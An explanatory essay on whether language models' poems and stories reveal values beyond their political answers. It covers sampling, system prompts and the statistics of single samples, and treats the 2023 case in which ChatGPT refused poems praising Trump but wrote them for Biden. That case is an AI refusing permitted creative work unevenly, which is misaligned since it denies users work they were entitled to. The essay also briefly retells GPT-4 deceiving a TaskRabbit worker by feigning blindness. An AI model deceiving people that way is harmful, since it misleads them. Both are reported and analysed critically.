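# Do the poems and stories that AI models write reveal values beyond their political answers?

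## What does the question ask, and what counts as unprompted?

Large language models, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time. People ask these assistants for facts and code, and also for poems and stories, in which some readers find a political or moral outlook, as many did in 2023 with ChatGPT's poems about Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Researchers who want to know a model's politics usually ask it directly about issues, parties or politicians, often with a questionnaire, and score the replies. Those replies are the model's explicit political answers. Whether its creative writing reveals values beyond them depends first on where the words of a poem come from, because much that looks like an author's choice has a more ordinary origin.

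### How a model arrives at a poem

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software writes by sampling, which means that it draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. (Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The user's text is called the prompt, and the text that the model adds is called the completion.

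Every word drawn becomes part of the context for the next one, so small chance differences grow. Suppose a model's poem opens with "The lighthouse" on one run and "My grandmother" on another, because both openings had a fair probability. The first poem will probably go on to the sea and the second to a kitchen. Each poem is a single draw from the model's whole spread of probabilities, so neither is its "real" poem.

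A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Here *s(w)* is the model's raw score for a word and *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. At *T* = 0.5 the probability of "all" in the example above would rise from 0.44 to about 0.58, and that of "that" would fall from 0.08 to about 0.02. At *T* = 2 they would move closer together, to about 0.35 and 0.15. In fiction, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a higher temperature varies the content as well as the phrasing. Many systems also exclude the least likely words before drawing. With a cut-off at 0.9, "that" could never appear, because the three likelier words already cover 0.92 of the probability. A statement about what a model "tends to write"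 therefore means little without the settings.

Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable word, the same prompt often produces different poems. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. A tiny change can decide between two words that are almost equally probable. In the company's test, which *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* summarises, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, perhaps eight lines of verse, and then diverged.

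### What training and hidden text put into it

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have a model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers when it is wrong. This produces a base model, which only continues text. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a similar instruction about gravity. A base model given "Write a poem about a kettle" might likewise reply with another writing exercise. Jurafsky and Martin also note that people from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training text, which skews the output toward their topics and perspectives.

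Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a consistent manner. Developers train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and then on problems with checkable answers. The marked pairs probably matter most for poetry, because a poem has no correct answer to check. If the people who marked the pairs liked poems with hopeful endings, training would make such endings more likely, and a reader could easily take the hope for the model's own outlook.

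Political answers pass through the same process, but with more deliberate attention. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Similarly, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour, says its models should default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the document is partly a target to train toward, and doesn't claim that the models already meet it. So an explicit political answer is no purer a record of a model's leanings than a poem is. The poems are interesting because a company that has worked hard on political answers may have left poems mostly alone.

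A model's input also includes text that the user never sees. Chat systems wrap each request in a chat template, hidden formatting that marks where the user's turn begins and where the assistant's should start, and usually put a system prompt of standing instructions in front. The template changes the completion a great deal. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found that models given the line "Let's think step by step." inside a template often replied with a question about what the user wanted to think through. Without a template, a model continues the text it is given, which is why some researchers leave the template out.

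System prompts can also affect poetry. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted a line from Claude's 2025 system prompt under which Claude, when asked for a poem, "avoids using hackneyed imagery or metaphors or predictable rhyming schemes". A user who typed "write a poem" and got fresh imagery was seeing the result of an instruction. The line was gone from the Claude 4 prompt, and *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) infers that Anthropic had moved the behaviour into post-training. If so, someone who reads the whole system prompt may still miss an instruction of this kind.

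Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes an example in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the assistant declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the parent's request and got the axolotl. Anyone who had not read the system prompt would have attributed the axolotl to the model's imagination. The published prompt is also incomplete. When Willison asked the model about a tool that the prompt does not mention, it described further blocks covering memory, past chats and search. Kwon and Zou used only openly available models partly to avoid such additions.

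### How much a prompt leaves open

Prompts differ in how much they settle in advance. The examples here are invented, including the mayor.

| What the prompt fixes | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| An opening, with no subject | "Well, the thing is," | The kind of text and everything in it |
| A genre | "Write a poem." | The subject, and all that follows from it |
| A genre and a neutral subject | "Write a poem about a kettle." | What to make of the kettle |
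| A genre and a political subject | "Write a poem about rent control." | Which side to take, if any |
| A genre, a named person and praise | "Write a poem praising Mayor Ruth Halloran." | Which virtues to name, how warmly, and whether to comply |

When someone requests a poem, its form is prompted, and only what the request left open is unprompted. Each row leaves less open than the one before. We learn nothing about a model from the kettle in the kettle poem. But if the kettle belongs to a widow in forty poems out of fifty, the widow is unprompted content and needs explaining. The admiration in the poem for the mayor was requested, so it can be evidence only through comparison, for instance if the same request with a rival's name produces a less admiring poem or a refusal.

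Hidden instructions may account for the difference between a model's creative writing and its political answers. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, instructs the model to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. It also instructs the model to treat a request for persuasive political writing as a request for the best case that the position's defenders would make, and expressly not for Claude's own view.

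Even the prompts in the top row can influence what a model writes. Kwon and Zou call a prompt topic-neutral if it names no subject matter, and open-ended if it sets no particular task and implies no single right answer. Both "Actually," and "This article presents," are among their examples. The second plainly favors expository prose, and they found that the style of an opening changed the text that followed. Naming a genre has a stronger influence. "Write a poem" names no subject, but some subjects are common in poetry, and a model that has learned from many poems will have learned to write about them. Content is unprompted if the user did not ask for it, but it can still have explanations other than the model's preferences.

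*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) contains a real example of the second row, with essays instead of poems. Twenty models each wrote 20 essays on any topic they liked. Of the 400 essays, 38 were about memory and 28 about attention. Other common topics included silence, stillness and imperfection. Very few essays were informational or instructive, although most of what models write for users is. The models weren't asked to write about memory, but being asked for an essay may have partly prompted the topic, since personal essayists have long been fond of it.

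### Topic, theme, stance and value

Suppose a model is given only the prompt "Write a poem" and writes about an old woman who mends her late husband's fishing net while a company's trawlers unload across the harbour. At dusk, she gives the net to a neighbour's child.

The topic is what the text is about, in this case a woman mending a net, and two readers would hardly disagree on it. The theme is the idea the text keeps returning to, which here might be grief or how a skill outlives the person who had it. Reasonable readers could disagree about the theme, but each could point to lines that support their reading.

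A stance is the side that a text takes on an issue. If a poem mentions trawlers but doesn't condemn them, they could be scenery, even if one reader sees a protest against industrial fishing. Finding a stance requires signs of approval or disapproval, which are separate from the topic. Jurafsky and Martin mention a study by Card and colleagues (2022) of how American politicians talk about immigrants. The topic stays the same, but words such as "hardworking" and "contribute" go with one framing, and "deport" and "reject" with another.

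A value is an end that someone favours over other ends. Any preference for tradition over efficiency in the net poem belongs first to the poem or to the old woman, and the same model could write a rousing ballad about the trawler crew on its next run. A model has a value orientation if it consistently favours some ends over others across many tasks, wordings and genres. This does not imply that the model feels or believes anything.

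Most overreading comes from treating evidence for one item on this list as evidence for the items below it. How often a model writes about a topic is a poor guide to anything further down. Kwon and Zou found that the GPT-OSS models hardly ever wrote about law when the prompt left the topic open, but were not necessarily worse than other models on tests of legal reasoning. Similarly, a model that often writes about the sea may not be good at marine biology or care about the oceans.

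### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who see a hidden outlook in AI poetry usually claim both that a model's creative texts share a recurring pattern and that the pattern expresses values which the model's explicit political answers do not show. The pattern could exist without expressing such values.

The pattern is real only if it recurs when the request is repeated. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) define a model's dispositions as "stable, model-specific regularities in output under repeated, controlled elicitation". They had models choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list, ran each combination of model and instruction 160 times, each in a fresh session, and reshuffled the list every time so that its order could not produce the result. For free-form poems, one would also want several wordings of the request and a rule for recognising the theme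 that different readers apply in the same way. One also needs a null, the result to expect if the model had no special tendency. For example, fifty poems full of moonlight are little evidence of such a tendency if human poets given the same request would mention moonlight as much.

It also matters whether a pattern belongs to one model or to many. *AI Revealed Preferences* found a fondness for memory in essays pooled from 20 models, so this fondness may reflect something the models share more than the character of any one of them.

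The claim about values requires all of this and more. The pattern has to concern ends, so a favourite topic is not enough, and it has to hold outside the genre in which someone first noticed it. The second condition is hard to meet. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models that had written similar essays did different things when they were given tools and could do as they liked. The evidence also has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the habits of the genre, the taste of the people who rated responses, or a line in a system prompt.

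The word "beyond" implies a comparison. Researchers have to ask the same model explicit political questions, under the same settings and on the same matters as the poems, and find a difference larger than the variation among the answers themselves. That variation can be considerable. Jung and colleagues cite earlier work in which the profiles that models gave of themselves changed when researchers reworded the questions. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Anthropic's system prompt lets Claude decline to share opinions on contested political topics, and any poem that takes a stance will go "beyond" an answer the model withheld. To show that the poem reveals a value the answers lack, researchers would have to get past the refusal or compare the poem with something other than a direct reply, such as the choices the model makes in ordinary tasks.

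## How much can a single poem show?

In early 2023, ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities but wrote one about Joe Biden's. Screenshots of the two replies became the best-known example of people reading politics into AI poetry. The case is also well documented because reporters and researchers repeated the requests over the next three months, and OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, commented publicly.

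### The Trump and Biden poems

In an early pair of screenshots, a Twitter user called Echo Chamber asked ChatGPT to "create a poem admiring Donald Trump". According to Fox News, ChatGPT replied that it did not have the capacity "to have opinions or feelings about any specific person", then wrote a glowing poem about Biden. A columnist who asked for stories instead got one in which Biden beats Trump in a debate, but not one in which Trump wins. The Fox News host Laura Ingraham showed the poem requests on air and, The Daily Beast reported, said she feared the chatbot was becoming a tool of the left.

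The most widely shared pair appeared on Twitter on 1 February. ChatGPT again declined to write "a poem about the positive attributes of Trump" but wrote the Biden version. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reported that the tweet had 29 million views. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, called the matter "a serious concern". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that the company was working on more neutral default settings and that this was "harder than it sounds".

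Staff at OpenAI could not explain the refusal either. They told Semafor that since the launch they had noticed ChatGPT declining some requests it should have met. Semafor also heard that OpenAI had never trained the model, or written any rule, to avoid Trump. It suggested that the refusal could have been an accidental result of training. Graders would have marked down incendiary replies, and a lot of online writing about Trump is vitriolic, so the model may have learned to associate his name with incendiary replies.

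Some critics thought OpenAI had done it on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told The College Fix, a US university news site, that the company had retrained ChatGPT to follow "left-wing ideology". In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI replied to critics in general that its guidelines tell reviewers not to favour any political group, and that biases that still emerge are "bugs, not features". It conceded that ChatGPT sometimes wrongly refused requests, and promised reviewers clearer instructions about controversial figures. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told The Information "We made a mistake", but he meant that the company had been slow to let users customise the chatbot. The screenshots are equally consistent with an accident and a deliberate policy.

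Several outlets tried the requests themselves. Snopes, a fact-checking site, reported the same difference on 31 January. So did a tester at AllSides, a site that rates media bias, in *Biased AI?*. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* and The College Fix later confirmed it, as did Brookings' *The politics of AI* in the spring. But Thapa (2023), in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi*, got a mostly positive poem about Trump two days after the viral tweet and concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

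| Date in 2023 | Who asked | Kind of request | Result for Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | AllSides | A poem admiring him | Refusal, citing "divisive and controversial actions or statements" |
| 3 February | Thapa | A poem on him | Poem, calling his legacy "a subject of debate" |
| February | Fox Business | A poem admiring him | Refusal, with an offer of an objective poem instead |
| After 17 February | The College Fix | A poem admiring him | Refusal to admire or criticise "any political figure" |
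| Mid-April | Brookings | A poem about him | Refusal |
| Early May | Brookings | A poem about him | Poem |

In these checks, whenever ChatGPT refused to write the poem about Trump, it wrote the one about Biden. It wrote the Biden poem for The College Fix less than a minute after saying it could not admire any political figure.

Thapa may have gotten the poem by chance, or ChatGPT may have been less likely to refuse a plain request for a poem than a request for admiration. But wording can't fully explain the difference, because Brookings also made a plain request ten weeks later, and ChatGPT refused it. The change in May could also reflect an update to ChatGPT or chance. Brookings asked ChatGPT each of its political questions three times, but doesn't report how many times it requested the poem.

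The reasons ChatGPT gave varied more than its behaviour did. It told AllSides that Trump was too divisive, and told others that it had no opinions or took no sides. Those last two reasons would have ruled out the Biden poem too. Refusal messages are sampled text like any other completion, and these are poor evidence of what caused the refusals.

The case showed that, for about ten weeks, ChatGPT was more likely to refuse a poem about Trump than the same poem about Biden, and people with different politics could reproduce this. That is a legitimate complaint about a product, whatever the cause. But with only two names, nobody could tell whether the difference was due to party or to something else about the two men. AllSides admitted that two names were a tiny sample, tried a few more, and still found it hard to say which people ChatGPT would refuse to write poems about. Thapa got a poem praising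 Vladimir Putin, which hardly fits a simple rule against controversial leaders.

The case did not reveal a theme or outlook that the model had chosen freely. A refusal has no theme, and although the Biden poem that Fox Business printed called him "a leader with a heart of gold", the user had asked for admiration. Brookings used a plain request that let the model decide how to judge the subject, but it reported only whether ChatGPT wrote a poem, not what the poem was like.

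### Chance in a single pair

Some of the difference in any one pair of screenshots could be luck. Suppose that ChatGPT had refused 30% of such requests at random, whoever the poem was about. The probability that it would refuse the Trump poem and write the Biden poem is then

$$0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$$

About one in five users who tried both would have seen what the viral tweet showed, and another one in five would have seen the reverse and could have posted it just as indignantly.

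The repeated checks make chance a much less likely explanation. Snopes, AllSides, Fox Business, The College Fix and, in April, Brookings all found the difference. If we count Thapa's result as a sixth pair with no difference, random refusals would produce the difference in at least five of six pairs only about once in 500 times. The true probability is somewhat higher, because an outlet that found no difference had less reason to publish. Even so, the checks are far better evidence than the original tweet, which had 29 million views.

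### What one draw says about a rate

Poems with open content raise the same problem. In December 2022, before the Trump controversy, Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2022) published a post about using poems to find out ChatGPT's opinions. ChatGPT said it had no opinion when asked directly how it felt about the estate tax, but when asked for a poem about the tax, it wrote five stanzas ending with a call for the wealthy to "pay their fair share". This looks like a clear case of a poem going beyond an explicit political answer.

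The post's author then generated some of the poems again. ChatGPT condemned athlete's foot every time. Its first poem about J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving director of the FBI, had accused him of "bending the law", but later attempts were about as likely to favor him as to condemn him. The author pictures the possible poems as a landscape. The valley for "athlete's foot is bad" is so wide that nearly every poem ends up there, while a poem about Hoover starts on a ridge and can go either way. A reader could not have predicted this variation from the first Hoover poem, because it condemned him as firmly as the athlete's foot poem condemned the fungus.

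In the post, ChatGPT also praises China's leadership and attacks its government, then praises America's government and criticises its leadership. This need not reflect a political theory, since a crossed pattern like this would appear one time in eight if each of the four verdicts were a coin flip. The author was unsure how stable the pattern was.

We can put numbers on how little one poem tells us. Suppose a prompt, under fixed settings, produces poems with some feature at a fixed rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this rate the prompt's elicitation probability, and one way it describes of measuring the rate is to sample many outputs and count those with the feature. A 95% interval is the range of rates that remain plausible after the count. The standard exact method excludes a rate only if it would produce a count at least as high as the one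 observed, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time.

| Poems with the feature | Poems drawn | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 6 | 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 | 50 | 45% to 74% |

With one draw, the chance of a hit is the rate itself, so the method rules out only rates below 2.5%. If someone asks for one poem and it has a widow in it, they can rule out that widows appear in fewer than one poem in forty. Widows could still appear in one poem in thirty or in every poem.

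Finding nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a sceptic asks for 50 poems and no widow appears. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

or about 6%. (The two-sided method in the table would allow 7%.) The sceptic has shown that widows are uncommon, but has no grounds for accusing the person who posted the first poem of making it up.

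### How far one poem should change a reader's mind

Even a well-measured rate needs a null to compare it with. The likelihood ratio makes that comparison: it is the probability that a model with the supposed disposition would write such a poem, divided by the probability that an ordinary model would. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{disposed})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{ordinary})}$$

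Suppose that a model especially disposed towards nostalgia would write nostalgic poems 60% of the time, and that 30% of ordinary poems are nostalgic. One nostalgic poem then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, which doubles the odds that the model has this disposition. A reader who had thought the disposition 10% likely should now think it about 18% likely. The poem is evidence, but the reader's opinion should still rest mostly on other grounds.

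Now suppose that the reader draws ten poems independently and six are nostalgic. Each hit multiplies the odds by 2, and each miss multiplies them by 0.4/0.7:

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{6} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{4} \approx 64 \times 0.107 \approx 6.8$$

The same reader should raise their estimate from 10% to about 43%. If someone had posted only the six nostalgic poems and left out the other four, the odds would seem to have risen by a factor of 64, and the reader's estimate would have reached 88%. If only three of the ten poems had been nostalgic, the odds would have fallen by a factor of about six.

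Ten poems requested one after another in the same chat aren't ten independent samples, because each becomes part of the context for the next. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab noticed that ChatGPT became more fixed in one opinion as a conversation went on. Even ten independent samples from one prompt don't show what a different prompt would produce.

People who post poems rarely mention how often ordinary poems show the same trait, which matters a great deal. If 55% of ordinary poems were nostalgic, a single nostalgic poem would raise the odds by only 9%. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab post raises this problem about its own method, since poems tend to take positions and may more often be odes than critiques. ChatGPT also wrote a friendly poem about cockroaches, but the ode form may explain that better than any sympathy for insects.

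A single poem can be strong evidence of a model's disposition when its theme is very rare in ordinary poems. If a theme appeared in 1% of ordinary poems and 20% of poems by models with the disposition, seeing it once would multiply the odds that a model has the disposition by 20. But readers usually pick the theme after reading the poem. Almost any poem contains something that very few others share, such as the old woman's fishing net in the earlier example. A special fondness for fishing nets would explain that poem very well, but nobody would have thought such a fondness likely beforehand, so it remains unlikely even after its odds are multiplied by a large number. Readers can avoid this problem by naming the theme before asking for a new poem.

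### Which poems people get to see

All of this assumes that we see a poem drawn at random. A poem on social media has usually reached us because somebody found it striking. If an odd output has probability *p* and *n* people each ask for one poem, the chance that at least one of them gets it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the rate is 1% and 1,000 people ask, the chance that at least one gets the odd poem is 99.996%. About ten of them should get it, and only one has to post it. Jones and colleagues estimate the risk that a model will do something harmful after release with a more general version of the formula, in which each request has its own probability. They point out that companies test models on hundreds or thousands of requests, while released models process billions a day, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing can still appear after release.

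By early 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, according to Brookings. If one in a thousand had asked for one political poem, ChatGPT would have written about 100,000 poems, and an oddity that occurs in one of every 10,000 poems would have appeared about ten times.

Selection also makes a poem much weaker evidence about which model wrote it. If one model writes an odd poem 10% of the time and another does so 1% of the time, a reader who draws one poem at random and gets an odd one has a likelihood ratio of ten to one in favour of the first model. But if 1,000 people try and any odd poem gets posted, a post is almost certain to appear with either model, so seeing one is almost no evidence about which model it came from.

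Fox Business repeated the requests behind several viral ChatGPT outputs. It got similar replies about Trump and Biden, and ChatGPT again refused to argue for fossil fuels. But when the reporters asked it to define a woman, ChatGPT answered "an adult human female", not the widely reported definition based on gender identity. All of these screenshots were equally convincing before anyone repeated the requests.

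A screenshot of a poem may also leave out the earlier conversation. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Lessons from a Chimp*, which discusses research on AI "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In a famous story, GPT-4 tries to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Similarly, a poem that seems to come from a bare request may follow ten messages of political argument.

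Summerfield and colleagues compare such stories with research in the 1960s and 1970s on whether apes could learn language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but her trainers had not worked out how often apt combinations would arise by chance. The researcher Herb Terrace documented every interaction with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. His analysis led to the field's collapse. Researchers can make the same two checks on poems by counting the dull ones and looking at what the request suggested.

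### What a surprising poem is good for

One text can still prove that something is possible. If a screenshot of a model's poem is genuine, the model can write such poems, and a claim that it never does is false. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of model deception that claims only this much, calling its single example an "existence proof". For some behaviours, possibility alone is important. A model that gives usable instructions for a chemical weapon once in 100,000 requests is dangerous, and *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for efficiently finding realistic examples of such rare behaviours. A value orientation, however, is by definition a tendency, and a poem that a model writes once in 100,000 requests is no evidence of one.

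A surprising poem can also be a good reason to run a proper test. In *Is Chat Gpt Biased Against Conservatives?*, McGee (2023) noticed that ChatGPT seemed to write kinder limericks about liberals than about conservatives, and expanded the sample to 80. All ten about Trump were negative and all ten about Biden were positive. Ten out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these two names and this prompt.

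The study has other weaknesses that more limericks would not have fixed. Dallas Card sets them out in the blog post *ChatGPT Hobbyists*. McGee seems to have judged the tone of the limericks by himself, and never explained why he picked these 14 people. His liberals were mostly politicians, and his conservatives mostly pundits and entertainers. All five limericks about one of the conservatives, the television host Greg Gutfeld, were positive. Card also asks why limericks should be evidence of political bias in general. McGee also seems to have counted the early limericks that gave him the idea, which could not test it because they had already shown the pattern.

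Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, ran a broader test. They started with 21 prompts based on a New York Post article about ChatGPT's bias and found most of the biases it alleged. They then put the names of 100 American political figures into template requests, such as "Write me a poem in praise of [name]", and added nearly a thousand questions from Quora. In all, they labelled 1,706 replies by hand.

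Reuter and Schulze had expected each reply to be either a refusal or not, but found a continuum. In 215 cases, ChatGPT answered a related and more acceptable question instead, much as it had offered Fox Business an objective poem about Trump. Checks that record only "refused" or "wrote it" miss such cases. In another 10,000 Quora questions, labelled by a program, the word "trump" was among the strongest predictors of refusal. Reuter and Schulze could not say whether ChatGPT was avoiding the name or whether people who mention Trump tend to ask things that it would refuse anyway. They submitted each prompt only once, and suggested that later work repeat the prompts to measure the effect of randomness. Later research, such as *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), has studied refusals about political figures on a larger scale and in many languages. That paper also covers facts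 that a model leaves out when it does answer.

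## What do models write about when no subject is given?

In the Trump and Biden case, users chose the subject of every poem. If a prompt names no subject and a model keeps returning to the same one, the user's choice can't explain the repetition. The largest collection of responses to such prompts is Kwon and Zou's, published in February 2026. Hobbyists have tried looser versions of this test with songs and wishes, and Anthropic has let copies of Claude talk to each other about anything.

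### 256,000 texts from 36 openings

Kwon and Zou wrote 36 short openings, six in each of six styles: conversational phrases ("Actually,"), introductions to step-by-step reasoning ("Let's break this down."), statements of a wish to talk, rhetorical questions ("Shall we explore something?"), introductions to an article, and punctuation alone.

The study used 16 openly available models: two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, five Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. It left out the chat template. For each text, a program picked an opening at random and the model wrote up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1. Each model produced 16,000 texts, or about 440 per opening.

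Without a template, models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. This happened in 6.8% of the texts, and the researchers cut those off where the repetition began. They then used the larger GPT-OSS model, one of the 16 under study, as an LLM judge to give each text a broad category, such as mathematics, and a narrower one, such as topology. The judge could not label 3.8% of the texts, so the researchers dropped them.

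The remaining texts covered 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, from archaeology to fashion. But the four model families differed in what they wrote about most.

| Family | Typical content | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) | Together 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek |
| Llama | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) | Least technical content of the four |
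| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%) | 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama, under 0.05% for GPT-OSS |
| Qwen | Multiple-choice exam questions | A cluster found mainly in Qwen's texts |

These differences are easy to exaggerate. DeepSeek wrote about religion in about one in 22 texts, and mathematics and programming were among the top five categories for every family, including Llama. Still, the researchers had expected less variation in topics because all the families are competent at similar tasks, according to Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study.

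### How solid the family differences are

A judge that labels its own family's texts might be biased, so Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel about 33,000 of the texts. All three judges gave the same category to 63% of them. Many disagreements were between neighbouring fields such as medicine and biology, and every judge put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts under programming or mathematics. The human check was only a rough look at about 200 labels. GPT-OSS's lean toward technical subjects is far too large for labelling errors to explain. DeepSeek's lead over Qwen in religion is only two percentage points, so I put less weight on it.

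The openings themselves could also have produced the pattern. To test this, the researchers split the 36 openings into two halves ten times and compared the resulting categories, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The average was 0.06. But each half contained three openings of every style, so the test shows only that the choice of openings within a style made little difference. Style did affect the subject. Introductions to articles led to more medicine and biology, while conversational, step-by-step and punctuation openings led to more mathematics and programming. The 27.1% for GPT-OSS is an average over six styles in equal numbers, so a different mix would give a different figure.

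From a single text, a simple classifier could identify the model family 80% of the time but the exact model only 50% of the time, mostly because models in the same family wrote about similar things. DeepSeek's two models were less alike than members of the other families, so "DeepSeek writes about religion" is a shaky generalisation.

Training data probably explains much of this. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions come from exam material in its training, and some of DeepSeek's repetitive text looked like a stored conversation between a person and a GPT model. All 16 models had already been through post-training, so Together AI goes too far in describing the method as a glimpse of what a model has learned "before alignment and prompting take over". Leaving out the template removes a cue but doesn't undo the training. In more than a quarter of the repetitive texts from GPT-OSS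 and Qwen, the repeated phrases included polite assistant phrases such as "let me know" or "feel free to".

The topics a model chooses also don't measure its ability. When Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the difficulty of the technical texts, it rated 68% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, against 28% of Llama's. That gap doesn't establish that GPT-OSS is better at programming. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts but, as noted earlier, was not necessarily worse at legal reasoning. According to Kwon and Zou, a prompt with a real task guides a model strongly and brings out knowledge that the model would seldom produce when prompted only with "Actually,".

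### What the chat template changes

The study's main limitation is that hardly anyone uses a model this way. With the template in place, models often ask what the user wants, so their topic preferences have little chance to appear.

The template also changes creative writing when the user does make a request. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each, with and without the template. With it, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Much of the sameness depends on the template, so reading only the metaphors written with it could give the false impression that language models favor rivers.

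Both sets of metaphors are real model output, but they come from different conditions. The condition with the template is the relevant one for a poem that ChatGPT or Claude wrote in an ordinary chat. In such a chat, a user who wants the model to choose the subject has to say so, and the wording of that request can also suggest a subject.

### Songs about being an AI

In 2025 a hobbyist offered to make an eight-second video of whatever a model most wanted to see. The 25 models and variants that took part produced about 51 ideas, many of them for glowing sea life or softly lit nature scenes. Four models, each from a different developer, described a lone astronaut in front of a cosmic background.

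In 2026 the same person had models design songs with music videos, and this time three of the first four songs were plainly about being an AI. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote as a data centre buried in the Nevada desert and bitter about its users. GPT-5.1 wrote a duet with an imagined user, and GPT-5.2 wrote as a library that knows oceans only from descriptions. The fourth song, by Claude Opus 4.5, was about how simple rules produce complex order, and turned to the singer's own nature only near the end.

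Two albums followed. Gemini's traced the decay of a VHS tape over six tracks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten tracks about thresholds, including twilight, the edge of sleep and the surface of a black hole, and ended with a song whose singer does not yet know what it is. The hobbyist concluded that models with a free choice mostly write about some version of themselves, arguing that a single song could be a fluke but ten tracks are enough to be a pattern.

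They would be if they were ten separate attempts. But Claude planned all ten in one completion, and the prompt required a "cohesive collection" built on one concept. Once the model had settled on thresholds, the other tracks had to be about thresholds too. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a group of related ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

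Here *n* is the number of tracks and *ρ* is the correlation between tracks on the same album. Ten tracks count as ten observations if *ρ* is 0, as 1.2 if it is 0.8, and as one if it is 1. For an album that has to follow a concept, *ρ* must be close to 1. By the method used earlier for poems, ten independent songs on one theme would put the model's rate for that theme between 69% and 100%, while one album, counted as one observation, puts it between 2.5% and 100%.

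Only the last of the ten tracks on Claude's album is openly about being an AI, and the hobbyist interprets the other nine through that one. Gemini's album never mentions AI, so calling it a self-portrait takes even more interpretation. A better argument in the post is that Claude's earlier song had the same cerebral, detached manner as its album, though these are only two samples, from two versions of Claude.

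The album prompt also contained cues that could influence the choice of subject. It described the task in capital letters as a self-expression project and included the line "You are the artist". A model trained to present itself as an AI is largely following instructions if it responds by writing about being an AI. The prompt later advised against complex human faces, which video generators handle badly. That advice would favor an album about tapes or twilight over one about a marriage or a family quarrel.

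The hobbyist's one properly testable prediction was that an album by a GPT model would be about the model's relationships with users and would treat the model's own nature abstractly. A fair test would need perhaps twenty albums, each designed in a fresh session, with half the prompts leaving out the talk of self-expression.

### Wishes for libraries

In another, far larger informal experiment, 1,610 AI agents running on 54 models were asked what prompt they would choose purely for their own enjoyment. Many chose prompts about libraries with endless archives, sentient shelves or immortal librarians.

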